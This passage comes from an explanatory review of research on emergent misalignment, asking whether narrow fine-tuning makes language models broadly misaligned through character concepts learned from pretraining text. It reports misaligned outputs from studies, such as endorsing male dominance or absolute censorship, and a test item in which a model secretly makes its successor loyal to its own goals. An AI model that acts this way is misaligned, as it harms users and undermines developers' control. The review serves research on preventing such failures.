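The team also tested whether the pages could cause emergent misalignment by themselves. For each of three features, they took the 50,000 highest-ranked pages, scored them for quality and harmful content, and had a language model write a question that each page might answer. They kept the best 1,000 pairs of questions and pages. In one version of the dataset, GPT-4o mini removed web clutter from the page but preserved its content and tone. In the other, it used the page as inspiration for a new question and answer. The team repeated both procedures with random pages.

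The table shows results for the two Gemma models after training on 1,000 pairs at the higher of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights). The figures in brackets are the shares of incoherent answers.

| Training answers | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 3: misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, top-ranked pages | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| Human text, random pages | 3.8% (66%) | 1.7% (37%) |
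| Synthetic text, top-ranked pages | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
| Synthetic text, random pages | 3.8% (9%) | 4.0% (9%) |

Training on human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. Incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned, which hides some of the effect. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, about 9% were misaligned after training on the top-ranked human pages and about 11% after training on random human pages, so the villains on the top-ranked pages don't seem to be responsible for the misalignment. Wang and colleagues had also found that human-written data produced garbled text and very little coherent misalignment.

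Synthetic answers worked better, even across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% misalignment after training on pairs derived from Gemma 3's pages. The content of the source pages seems to matter too, since synthetic answers based on random pages caused less misalignment. However, the team chose top-ranked pages for their harmful content but used every random page it drew, so some of the difference may come from this selection rather than from the features. Even the best synthetic set had a much smaller effect than bad medical advice, which made Gemma 3 misaligned 35% of the time.

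Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the synthetic answers worked because of their question-and-answer format or because a language model wrote them. Li and colleagues have shown that format alone can make a large difference.

Text can teach a model a concept without making the Assistant act on it, so the failure of the human-written pages doesn't rule out such text as the source of the villain features. A fan page about Sauron contains a lot of information about what villains are like, but as a reply from an assistant, it suggests only that the assistant knows about Tolkien's work. If the persona selection model is right, training on such replies should do little to change the Assistant's character. No amount of insecure code would teach a model what a villain is, but as a reply to an unsuspecting user, it suggests a malicious author. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that the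 synthetic answers tie a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, without teaching the model a new one.

The success of the synthetic answers doesn't show where the features came from either. Bad medical advice also triggers them, and models presumably didn't learn about villains from that. To find out what a model would lack without certain text, researchers have to leave that text out of pretraining.

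One of Gemma 3's features responds to science fiction about AI and dystopian futures. Steering toward this feature caused misaligned answers only 4% of the time, but steering the medically misaligned model away from it cut misalignment from 35% to 4%. If training on text about evil AI contributes this much to misalignment, a model trained on very little of it should be harder to misalign.

### Pretraining without the evil robots

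In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether AI assistants behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying mainly the text about AI.

The researchers made the filtered version using a list of forbidden terms. Some terms, including "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough on their own to get a document removed. Others counted only in combination, when a word for an intelligent machine or similar entity appeared along with a negative word such as "kills" or "manipulates". The researchers preferred removing too much to missing something, and the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a podcast transcript that advertised a free networking course and then discussed "genocidal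 conflict" with another intelligent species. They replaced the removed documents by repeating ones that had passed the filter.

Other versions had the full text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These ranged from research papers to film plots, and each described an AI facing a difficult choice and behaving either well or badly. The researchers added them either throughout pretraining or only near the end.

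The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these questions, which came from articles about AI safety. They did not use the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, for the documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows the results after assistant training, without a system prompt.

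| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Bad examples in the last tenth | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 |
| Bad examples in a short final stage | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |

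Filtering cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples cut them to 9%. The good examples also helped on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

The benefit of filtering may be smaller than it looks. Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to no preference. That model was also the most likely to pick an option because of its position. Because the researchers averaged over both orders, this bias would push its score towards 50%. Part of the 14-point difference could therefore reflect weaker preferences in the unfiltered model rather than worse ones. After assistant training, the difference shrank to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the system prompt. The cost of pretraining also limited the researchers to one run per version. O'Brien, a co-author of the paper,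 has since called the improvement from filtering modest and the test simple.

### Bad examples with weak or opposite effects

When researchers added examples of bad AI characters throughout pretraining, misaligned choices rose only from 45% to 51% on the article questions and barely changed on the textbook questions. This is a smaller effect than we would expect if models simply imitated the AI characters they read about. After assistant training, the model trained on these examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model (27% against 35%). The same kind of documents had a much larger effect when the researchers added them late, and those models stayed worse even after assistant training.

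Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees plenty of bad behaviour early on may represent it more clearly, which would make the behaviour easier for later training to suppress. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the model with bad examples throughout pretraining became substantially less misaligned early in the last tenth of pretraining, when the proportion of bad examples had not changed.

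OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a partial replication. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones. They then trained both, and a third copy that had seen neither set, to reason about mathematics and code. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies scored in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in their study. On most tests of conversation, including questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, the copies trained on good and bad documents behaved about equally well, and neither did worse than the third copy. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good documents.

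OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to a model, though the researchers say they have no good explanation for the reversals. The main lesson for the dependence claim is that a model can have a concept of misconduct without being disposed to misbehave, and may need the concept to avoid the behaviour. The amount of villainy in a model's training text is therefore a poor guide to how badly the model will behave.

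The form of the text matters too. Tice and colleagues also tried teaching good behaviour through long fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the shorter documents about AIs facing hard choices. The shorter documents had an advantage because they closely matched the test, while much of a novel is scenery and plot. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that fiction is especially effective for teaching character.

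### Narrow fine-tuning of the filtered model

In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report an experiment that, unlike these tests, measures emergent misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning. They took four models that had been through assistant training: the unfiltered model, the filtered model, and the two with good or bad examples throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

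All four models became emergently misaligned on all three datasets. After training on bad medical advice, the filtered model told a user that men should make most decisions in all areas of life. After training on financial advice, the model with good examples recommended absolute censorship to a hypothetical ruler of the world. Misalignment rates varied between models, but no kind of pretraining consistently produced lower rates.

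This is strong evidence against the version of the dependence claim in which fine-tuning brings out the evil AI of science fiction. A model pretrained on very little text about such characters still became broadly misaligned. The experiment also shows that a model's ordinary behaviour does not reliably predict how easily narrow fine-tuning can make it misaligned. Before assistant training, the model with good examples had made misaligned choices less than a third as often as the filtered one, but it still became misaligned.

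However, the filtered model's training probably still included some bad AI characters. All four models went through identical assistant training, which included about 300,000 real chats from WildChat and 50,000 examples from the jailbreak dataset WildJailbreak. Some of these presumably ask the assistant to play an unrestricted character, and such prompts strongly activate latent #10 in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the filtered model before assistant training would be a cleaner test, and it should be possible because base models can also become emergently misaligned.

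A larger limitation is that the filter did not target text about human villains. A novel about a poisoner would pass unless it also mentioned something like a robot. So would the texts that OpenAI found to activate latent #10 most strongly, such as the airman's account of strafing a market and the seducer's sales pitch. If emergent misalignment draws on a general concept of a bad person, the filtered model had almost as much opportunity to learn that concept as the unfiltered one. The experiment therefore leaves largely untested the broader claim that emergent misalignment depends on character concepts learned from human stories.

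Pretraining helps determine where misbehaviour will appear after narrow fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a pretrained model's activations on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could predict from these activations how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to each question would be. This method can't identify which pretraining text is responsible.

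More targeted changes to training text may also alter how misalignment spreads. In a later experiment, Young and colleagues trained Nemotron 120B, a much larger model, on synthetic documents about AIs that can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a new token, but are otherwise aligned. They report that this training let them control where misalignment generalised. The documents kept the concept of a misaligned AI but specified when it applied.

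### What a filter would have to remove

Testing the dependence claim would require filtering depictions of people out of the training data. One version of the filter could remove novels, scripts and fan fiction. If a model trained on the remaining text still became emergently misaligned, fiction would not be necessary for emergent misalignment. The broader form of the claim could still be true, because the model could have learned about bad people from trial reports, biographies and online arguments.

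A test that filtered out all narrative data would be much harder to run. It would leave the model with little besides statutes, manuals, tables and code. Such a model could hardly answer a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, and teaching it to converse would put narrative data back, since conversation is dialogue. Researchers would need to measure misalignment on tasks the model could do, perhaps by fine-tuning it on unsafe wiring instructions and checking whether its tables of drug doses also become dangerous.

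A negative result would be hard to interpret because the filtered model might simply be less capable. Tice and colleagues mostly avoided this problem, since their filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered one. Removing most narrative data would probably reduce capability much more, so a fair comparison would need another model that had lost an equal amount of other text and reached a similar level of ability.

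Cost is only a moderate obstacle. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish, and models of that size are large enough to show the effect. They have released the models, so other researchers could train an autoencoder on the filtered base model and look for a counterpart to the toxic persona feature. Finding one would show that a model can form such a feature with very little text about bad AI.

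Researchers could also reduce the amount of narrative data in steps. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a similar experiment in an artificial world where each task has two variants, one of which the researchers call misaligned. They varied the misaligned share of the pretraining data between 32.5% and 100%, trained the models to produce the aligned variant, and then briefly fine-tuned them on the misaligned variant of one task in one domain.

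On a hard task, the misaligned variant's spread to other domains rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of its effect in the original domain as the pretraining share increased. The share made little difference on an easy task. The researchers suggest that when a behaviour is hard to learn, a model relies on earlier exposure to build the representations that let it generalise.

If language models work the same way, filtering out stories might still let simple kinds of misbehaviour spread but limit those that take more understanding, such as manipulation. The artificial world doesn't show what would happen with no exposure, because even its lowest setting included the misaligned variant in about a third of the data. Nothing in that world is harmful to anyone either, since "misaligned" is just the researchers' name for one of two rules.

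## Explanations that need no character

Narrow training might have broad effects for reasons that don't involve character concepts. Several research groups explain emergent misalignment by how fine-tuning changes a network: some changes are easier to make than others, some features lie close together, and some test questions resemble the training examples more than others do. These explanations challenge the fourth premise of the dependence claim, that nothing except a character concept could produce the same effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of this broad generalisation as contested, and points out that researchers cannot test the competing accounts against each other when each comes from a different training setup.

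### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one model on different narrow datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each copy by comparing its misaligned answers with its aligned ones. Nadaf, who reviews their work, reports that the directions from different copies had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. When the researchers removed one copy's direction from its activations at every layer, its misaligned answers fell from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from copies trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

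The copies also seem to rely on some of the same internal components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, by how far each pushed the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. When the researchers replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training, from 41.7% to 11.1% after sports training and from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training. Ten random sets of heads from the same layers all had less effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between the models. The percentages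 come from only nine prompts, so their exact values are uncertain.

This convergence supports the first premise, because separate training runs would be unlikely to produce the same route independently. It does not show what the route represents, and Soligo and colleagues allow that the full representation may have more than one dimension.

### Why a broad change can cost less

In a later paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues ask why training on bad medical advice doesn't produce a model that gives bad advice only on medicine. Both a narrow and a broad change would fit the training data, since the data contain no questions on other subjects. Which change results therefore depends on the optimisation procedure, which tends to find the one that reduces prediction error most for a given amount of movement in the weights.

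An invented example shows why this can favour the broad change. Suppose that a model's tendency to give bad advice depends on two weights, *u* and *v*, which both start at zero. The first acts through a strong signal present whenever anyone asks for advice, and the second through a weaker signal specific to medicine:

bad advice about medicine = 3*u* + *v*

bad advice about cars = 3*u*

Training on medical examples changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so *u* grows three times as fast as *v*. When the medical score reaches 1, *u* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.1. The score for cars is 0.9, although the model has seen no examples about cars. A purely medical solution would need *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, a change to the weights about three times as large. If the 3 and the 1 were swapped, making the medical signal stronger, the score for cars would reach only 0.1.

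*Follow the Gradient* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that the broad solution in real models reaches a lower error than the narrow one, is more stable (small disturbances to the weights harm it less), and has more influence on predictions about pretraining text. Its greater influence on these predictions suggests that the model already used the broad solution's direction for many purposes before fine-tuning.

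*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, a study by the research group EleutherAI (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), reports that Soligo and colleagues could produce narrow misalignment by adding a KL penalty, which discourages a model from departing from its original predictions. The narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. Other researchers compared several such defences and found none that fully preserved the narrow behaviour while preventing misalignment from spreading.

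*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) shows how much task accuracy can be lost by suppressing misalignment in a related setting, where a model picks up a hidden trait from another model's output. The strongest KL penalty cut misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6%, but accuracy on the training task fell by 12.3 percentage points. A more targeted penalty, which limited drift along a single trait direction, cut misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. In that setting, at least, a well-behaved solution can fit the task just as well, and the difficulty is steering training towards it.

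Zhang and colleagues searched for better-behaved solutions without adding a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. Runs that fitted the training data better were generally more misaligned. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training error also had the better alignment score. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the largest difference in alignment score within such a pair was about two points out of 100. This is consistent with the efficiency account, though changing the learning rate is a mild intervention and all the runs may have reached similar solutions.

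Nadaf measured how sharply a model's error curves along the weight directions that three bad-advice models had in common. The total curvature was about seven times that of matched random directions, so a small step along the shared directions changes the model a great deal. He did not repeat the measurement for a harmless fine-tune, which might also favour sensitive directions.

The efficiency account explains why training tends to produce a broad change, but it assumes a strong shared signal without explaining it. A concept of a malicious person would be such a signal if the model used it to predict many kinds of text, and so would a variable for careful as opposed to careless work. The account is therefore compatible with the character explanation but doesn't require a character.

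### Neighbouring features

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in which the broad effect is closer to an accident. It starts from the fact that the directions of a model's features partly overlap. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the activations *a* along one feature's direction *d*₁ by an amount η:

*a* → *a* + η*d*₁

The reading of a second feature with direction *d*₂ then changes by η(*d*₁ · *d*₂). If both directions have length 1, *d*₁ · *d*₂ is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.3, the second feature's reading changes 30% as much as the first's, even if the second feature had no part in the training task.

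This spillover matters only between features that lie unusually close together. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.014, so unrelated features would barely affect each other. Minegishi and colleagues propose that some features lie close together because they often occur together in pretraining. Training on insecure code could then strengthen a feature for malicious speech because it lies close to the feature for insecure code, without the model inferring anything about who wrote the code.

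The mechanism could explain why training on bad advice also shifts features for antonyms, nonsense and first-person narration. These have no obvious place in the concept of a villain, but they could be neighbours of features that do. However, almost any feature that shifts could be called a neighbour after the fact. A convincing test would be to measure the angles between features before fine-tuning and use them to predict which features will shift, and by how much. Nadaf points out that Minegishi and colleagues offer their derivation as an intuition and did not measure the gradients during training. Their method also assumes that the same dictionary of features describes the model before and after fine-tuning.

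Nadaf compares two broader families of explanation, which he calls inference and accumulation. Under inference, a model treats bad examples as evidence about their author. Under accumulation, training strengthens directions that serve the narrow task, and some of them also govern other behaviour. To tell the two apart, he trained one copy of his model on a mixture of bad data from four domains. He also trained four copies on one domain each and added their weight changes together. If broad misalignment were only an accumulation of side effects, the mixture should have had no more effect than the sum. The mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 115.6 for the sum.

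Nadaf takes this as support for inference, along with his earlier finding that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. Neither result is decisive. The log-probability of aligned answers also rose, and once he subtracted that rise, the mixture did worse than the sum. The earlier finding doesn't count against Minegishi and colleagues' account, in which the crucial geometry also arises during pretraining.

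### Damage from any fine-tuning

As a control, the same experiment fine-tuned a model on a mixture of harmless data from four domains. This raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, about 90% as much as the bad mixture did. Yet graders judged only 1.0% of this model's answers misaligned, compared with 26.9% for the model trained on the bad mixture. Most of the increase in log-probability therefore comes from fine-tuning itself, but the remainder, which is specific to bad data, accounts for the difference in what the models write.

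Zhang and colleagues connect such general effects with catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. A model that loses some of its safety training may fall back on patterns from pretraining without being taught a new character. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, and so did those with the most upvotes, to a lesser extent. A popular chemistry answer seems unlikely to suggest a malicious author.

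Forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It doesn't explain why training on bad answers does more damage than training on good answers to the same questions, and it fits poorly with Evans's report that base models, which have no assistant training to lose, also become misaligned. Nadaf mentions another proposal without a persona, from Wyse and colleagues (2025), in which fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent in its prompts. That account still relies on the model's understanding of people, so it would weaken the character explanation more than the dependence claim.

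### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues give the most sustained argument that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation. They propose that fine-tuning affects a question more the closer it lies to the training examples in the model's activation space. The procedure was as follows:

1. They took 2,000 prompts that people had written to chatbots and kept the 822 that a model told to be evil could answer harmfully.
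2. They ran the original model, before any narrow fine-tuning, on these prompts and on the training prompts. They averaged the activations for the training prompts to find their centre.
3. For each test prompt, they calculated its distance from this centre as 1 minus the cosine between the two.
4. They fine-tuned the model and had another language model rate how evil each new answer was, from 0 to 100.
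5. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20 and compared the average distance with the average rating.

Closer prompts tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. The correlation was only −0.07 in the original models, so closer prompts were not simply more likely to get bad answers from the start. The result is impressive because the distances come entirely from a model that has not yet been trained on the bad data.

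However, the correlation is across groups of prompts, and averaging over 20 prompts removes much of the variation between them. Zhang and colleagues predicted alignment scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning, and their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. Li and colleagues also found that open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets, so part of the correlation for those datasets may reflect how open-ended a prompt is. Open-endedness does not explain their results for insecure code.

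Distance is also a poor predictor of how small changes to a question affect the answers. When the researchers paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it, the answers often became much more or less evil, but the correlations between distance and these shifts were only −0.23 to 0.07. A direction that the researchers fitted to the evil ratings on other prompts did better, at 0.33 to 0.75. This direction is useful for prediction, but because it was fitted to the outcome, it doesn't reveal what the model is responding to.

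The account also has a gap. Good and bad medical answers can share the same questions, which are equally distant from any test prompt either way. Distance can therefore predict how far the effects of training will spread but not whether they will be harmful. Zhang and colleagues fill part of this gap. They found that fine-tuning shifts the activations on training and test prompts in similar directions, and that the shifts are more similar for test prompts that overlap more with the training prompts. They think the training answers set the direction of the change and the overlap affects how strongly it reaches other questions. The character account is a theory about what sets the direction, so both accounts could be true.

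### Format and a direction that backfired

If the distance account is right, changing the form of the training data should change the result, because the test questions are in ordinary conversational English. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while trying to preserve the content. The code versions caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%.

A defender of the character account could reasonably reply that changing the format can also change what an answer implies about its author. A person who tells a worried blood donor something false seems reckless, whereas a program that applies the same false rule might contain an honest mistake. The experiment kept the facts constant, but the apparent motive may have changed. To separate the effects of format and apparent motive, researchers could ask people to rate how malicious the writer of each version seems,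 then compare pairs with equal ratings.

Li and colleagues used the same idea to challenge the claim of a shared misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, the directions from medical and financial training had an average cosine of 0.77, close to what Soligo and colleagues had found. But the directions from medical training and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04, no more alike than unrelated directions. Before any direction was removed, the model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

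The two sets of results are compatible. Soligo and colleagues showed that a direction transfers between kinds of bad advice, and Li and colleagues reproduced the similarity for advice but not for code. Haseeb and Tahir also used three advice datasets to identify shared attention heads. Together, the results contradict the stronger claim that every case of emergent misalignment uses one common direction.

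The rise to 15.28% is harder to interpret. If the insecure-code model's misaligned answers contained more or less code than its aligned ones, the direction would partly represent code. Removing it from a medical model could then disrupt something unrelated to evil. Li and colleagues did not report the effect of removing a random direction, a comparison that would help to judge this. The starting rate was also low, so the result needs repeating in a model with stronger misalignment.

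Using another method, Nadaf found more overlap between code and advice. His persona directions, which contrast a reckless speaker with a careful one, were shared across four domains, and code fitted the shared set almost as well as the other domains did. A model may have a general representation of recklessness, and training on insecure code may use only part of it.

### Fine-tuned models and models told to be evil

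If fine-tuning activated an evil persona, the result should resemble a model that has been asked to play one. Li and colleagues compared four models trained on insecure code with their original versions under two kinds of prompt. One told the model to be evil, and the other showed it eight evil answers to imitate. The table gives the correlation between how far a prompt was from the insecure-code data and how evil the answer was.

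| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The averages support this conclusion, but the results for individual models support it less clearly. For Olmo, an evil prompt gave almost the same correlation as fine-tuning. The average of −0.08 for evil prompts includes one strongly negative and one strongly positive result, so the correlation isn't consistently near zero.

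The comparison does rule out the model becoming the same evil character on every subject, but few defenders of the character account now claim this. Dubiński and colleagues found that a misaligned persona can depend heavily on cues that resemble the training data, and such a persona would also weaken as questions became less like that data. An explicit order to be evil applies to every question in the conversation, while a model trained on insecure code has learned only how to answer requests for code. Misalignment is therefore likely to spread differently in the two cases, even if both draw on the same character.

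### Which bad examples matter most

An account based on inferring the author's character suggests that the most incriminating examples should do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues tested the influence of individual examples in OpenAI's datasets of wrong advice about careers, education and cars. They used an approximation to this formula:

influence = −*b* · *H*⁻¹*e*

Here *b* measures how the model's tendency to misbehave changes with its weights, *e* measures how its error on one training example changes with them, and *H* describes the curvature of the overall training error. An example scores highly if learning it moves the weights in a way that also makes misaligned answers more likely.

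To check the scores, the researchers retrained OLMo 3 7B with some examples removed, averaging over 12 runs each time. The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on all the bad career advice. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Differences were larger when the researchers trained on only 5% of the data. One selection produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another only 20%.

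The most influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but these qualities explained only part of the effect. A separate classifier's harmfulness scores predicted the results less well than influence did. The researchers say they have no convincing hypothesis about which property of the data matters. Some of the difference probably comes from how well the model learns the task, since training on the least influential fifth also weakened the bad career advice itself.

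The examples that mattered most differed between models. For advice about cars, the correlation between different models' influence scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education some correlations were negative. Between two training runs of the same model, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.85. The differences between models are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the Bayesian account, in which models trained on similar human text should infer similar authors for a given answer. They are easier to explain if the effect depends on each model's particular geometry. But the researchers didn't rate how malicious each example's author seemed, which is the property that matters most in the character account.

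Superficial properties of the training data can matter too. In Nadaf's *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models that had been misaligned and then repaired at first seemed to resist being misaligned again, but the resistance disappeared once the training answers were equal in length. Nadaf notes that the difference in length was in the safe answers written for the repair, so it doesn't cast doubt on the original insecure-code result. It does show that an accidental feature of the data can look like a lasting change in a model's disposition.

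### Could stories have shaped the geometry?

All these measurements come from models pretrained on human text. Someone who thinks emergent misalignment depends on character concepts could therefore accept them and argue that the models learned the geometry from stories. Perhaps bad medical and financial advice lie close together because novels, news reports and arguments often describe people who are careless or malicious in more than one part of their lives. On this view, the direction is efficient because it represents such people, and the distance account describes how far the effects of that representation spread.

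Some evidence supports an early origin. Nadaf reports that Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) could extract persona vectors after a small fraction of one model's pretraining, and that these early vectors still steered the finished model. Minegishi and colleagues also attribute the closeness of features to what occurs together in pretraining text. These findings do not show that narrative data in particular is responsible.

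The reply also doesn't show that emergent misalignment depends on character concepts learned from stories, because a geometry that came from stories could have come from something else. The efficiency and distance accounts require only that bad medical advice and bad financial advice lie close together or share a strong signal, whatever the reason.

As a partial test, researchers could fine-tune Tice and colleagues' existing unfiltered and filtered models on several kinds of bad advice and measure the angles between the resulting directions in each. If the angles were about the same in both, stories about evil AI would have little effect on the angles, though stories about people still might.

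### What the accounts predict for an agent without stories

The rival explanations disagree most clearly about a non-narrative agent, a system trained without narrative data, for example by self-play or on sensor readings.

| Account | Would narrow bad training spread? | Where it would spread |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes, if one strong variable serves many tasks | To tasks that use the variable |
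| Feature geometry | Yes, if the agent's features overlap enough | To neighbouring features, harmful or not |
| Distance | Yes | To situations the agent represents as similar |
| Forgetting | Only if earlier training taught restraint that can be lost | Back towards behaviour from before that training |
| Character concept learned from stories | No | Nowhere beyond the trained task |

The first three accounts predict that some change will spread, but not specifically emergent misalignment. Feature geometry might make a robot clumsy in several unrelated ways, and distance might make it repeat one mistake in similar rooms. Broadly harmful behaviour would be most likely under the efficiency account, and only if the shared variable were related to harm.

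A warehouse robot might use a single caution variable to set its speed, grip and distance from people. If its developers fine-tune it on recordings of boxes stacked dangerously high, the efficiency account predicts that it may also start to drive too close to people, because lowering caution is an easy way to fit the recordings. If the robot represents stacking and driving very differently, the distance account predicts more unsafe behavior with crates and pallets than around people. A robot with a separate variable for each task might learn only to stack boxes too high.

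## Whether agents trained without stories could have a comparable concept

The warehouse robot's caution variable would be a unified concept, meaning a single internal variable that governs behaviour in many situations, so that changing it in one changes it in the others. The villain in the character account is a very broad concept of this kind. If systems trained without narrative data can form a similar concept, the dependence claim's fourth premise, that nothing else could play the same role, is doubtful even before anyone fine-tunes such a system on bad examples.

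### Self-taught game players

Marks and colleagues address this question briefly. They say that the networks that taught themselves chess, shogi and Go had no pretraining to draw on, so the agency they learned is "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like". This limited claim is right, since the networks never learned to simulate characters by predicting text.

But "shoggoth-like" here covers all goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a simulated character. An agent with one variable for exploiting its partners and an agent with a thousand unrelated habits would both count. So the remark rules out a persona in these networks, but not a unified concept.

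A Go program trained only by playing against versions of itself is also unlikely to have a comparable concept. It meets few kinds of opponent and gains little from telling them apart. Other agents that learn without stories have more varied training.

| Kind of agent | What it learns from | What might vary consistently in its training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reward alone | Scores for its own actions | The task, such as where the goal lies |
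| Trained by self-play or with varied partners | Scores earned among agents that behave differently | Partners' abilities and strategies |
| Trained to imitate recorded actions | The moves of many real players | Players' skill and style |
| Trained to predict video or sensor readings | What happens next in a recording | The habits or condition of whatever was recorded |

### What a shared variable saves

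The case for expecting unified concepts in such systems starts from prediction. Suppose that a network learns to predict the moves of many players, each of whom plays two games. In game A, half the players exploit their partner and half cooperate. In game B, each player does the same as in game A 90% of the time. If the network ignores game A, predicting game B is like predicting a fair coin toss, which costs 1 bit. If it uses the player's type, exploiter or cooperator, the average cost falls to

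−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Knowing the type saves about 0.53 bits per prediction. If behaviour in the two games were independent, knowing the type would save nothing, and training would not push the network to represent it.

| How often players do the same in game B | Bits saved per prediction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |

With only two games, the network could learn a direct link between them, which would hardly count as a concept. The advantage of a shared variable for the player's type grows with the number of games. Connecting every pair of ten games takes 45 links, while the shared variable needs only ten, one to each game. This calculation doesn't depend on stories, or even on the players being human.

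People seem to behave consistently enough that a network trained only on their moves in economic games could reduce its errors by estimating how cooperative each player is. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, a study of more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, found that willingness to cooperate was stable across settings and over time. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* reports that two general preferences, for cooperation and for punishment, capture people's behaviour across a large set of economic games played for money.

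Real players' consistency is probably well below the invented 90%. Even a saving of 0.03 bits could be worth learning over many millions of predictions, though a network with limited capacity might use it for something more useful. The finding of two preferences also suggests that the network would need at least two variables, so fine-tuning that weakened cooperation might not affect punishment.

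Recent experiments on synthetic data partly answer whether networks store hidden causes in this way. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The networks gave each factor its own set of directions, at right angles to the others, even when they had more room than they needed. This matches the case in which knowing the type saves nothing. If traits vary independently in the training data, a network tends to represent them separately, and changing one should have little effect on the rest.

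In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the outputs of simple automata that reacted to each other, each with a hidden memory state that affected what it did next. From the trained network's activations, the researchers could reconstruct almost perfectly what an ideal observer would believe about each automaton's state. They then replaced the network's belief about one automaton with a belief taken from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the prediction that the new belief implied, although some other processes were harder to steer.

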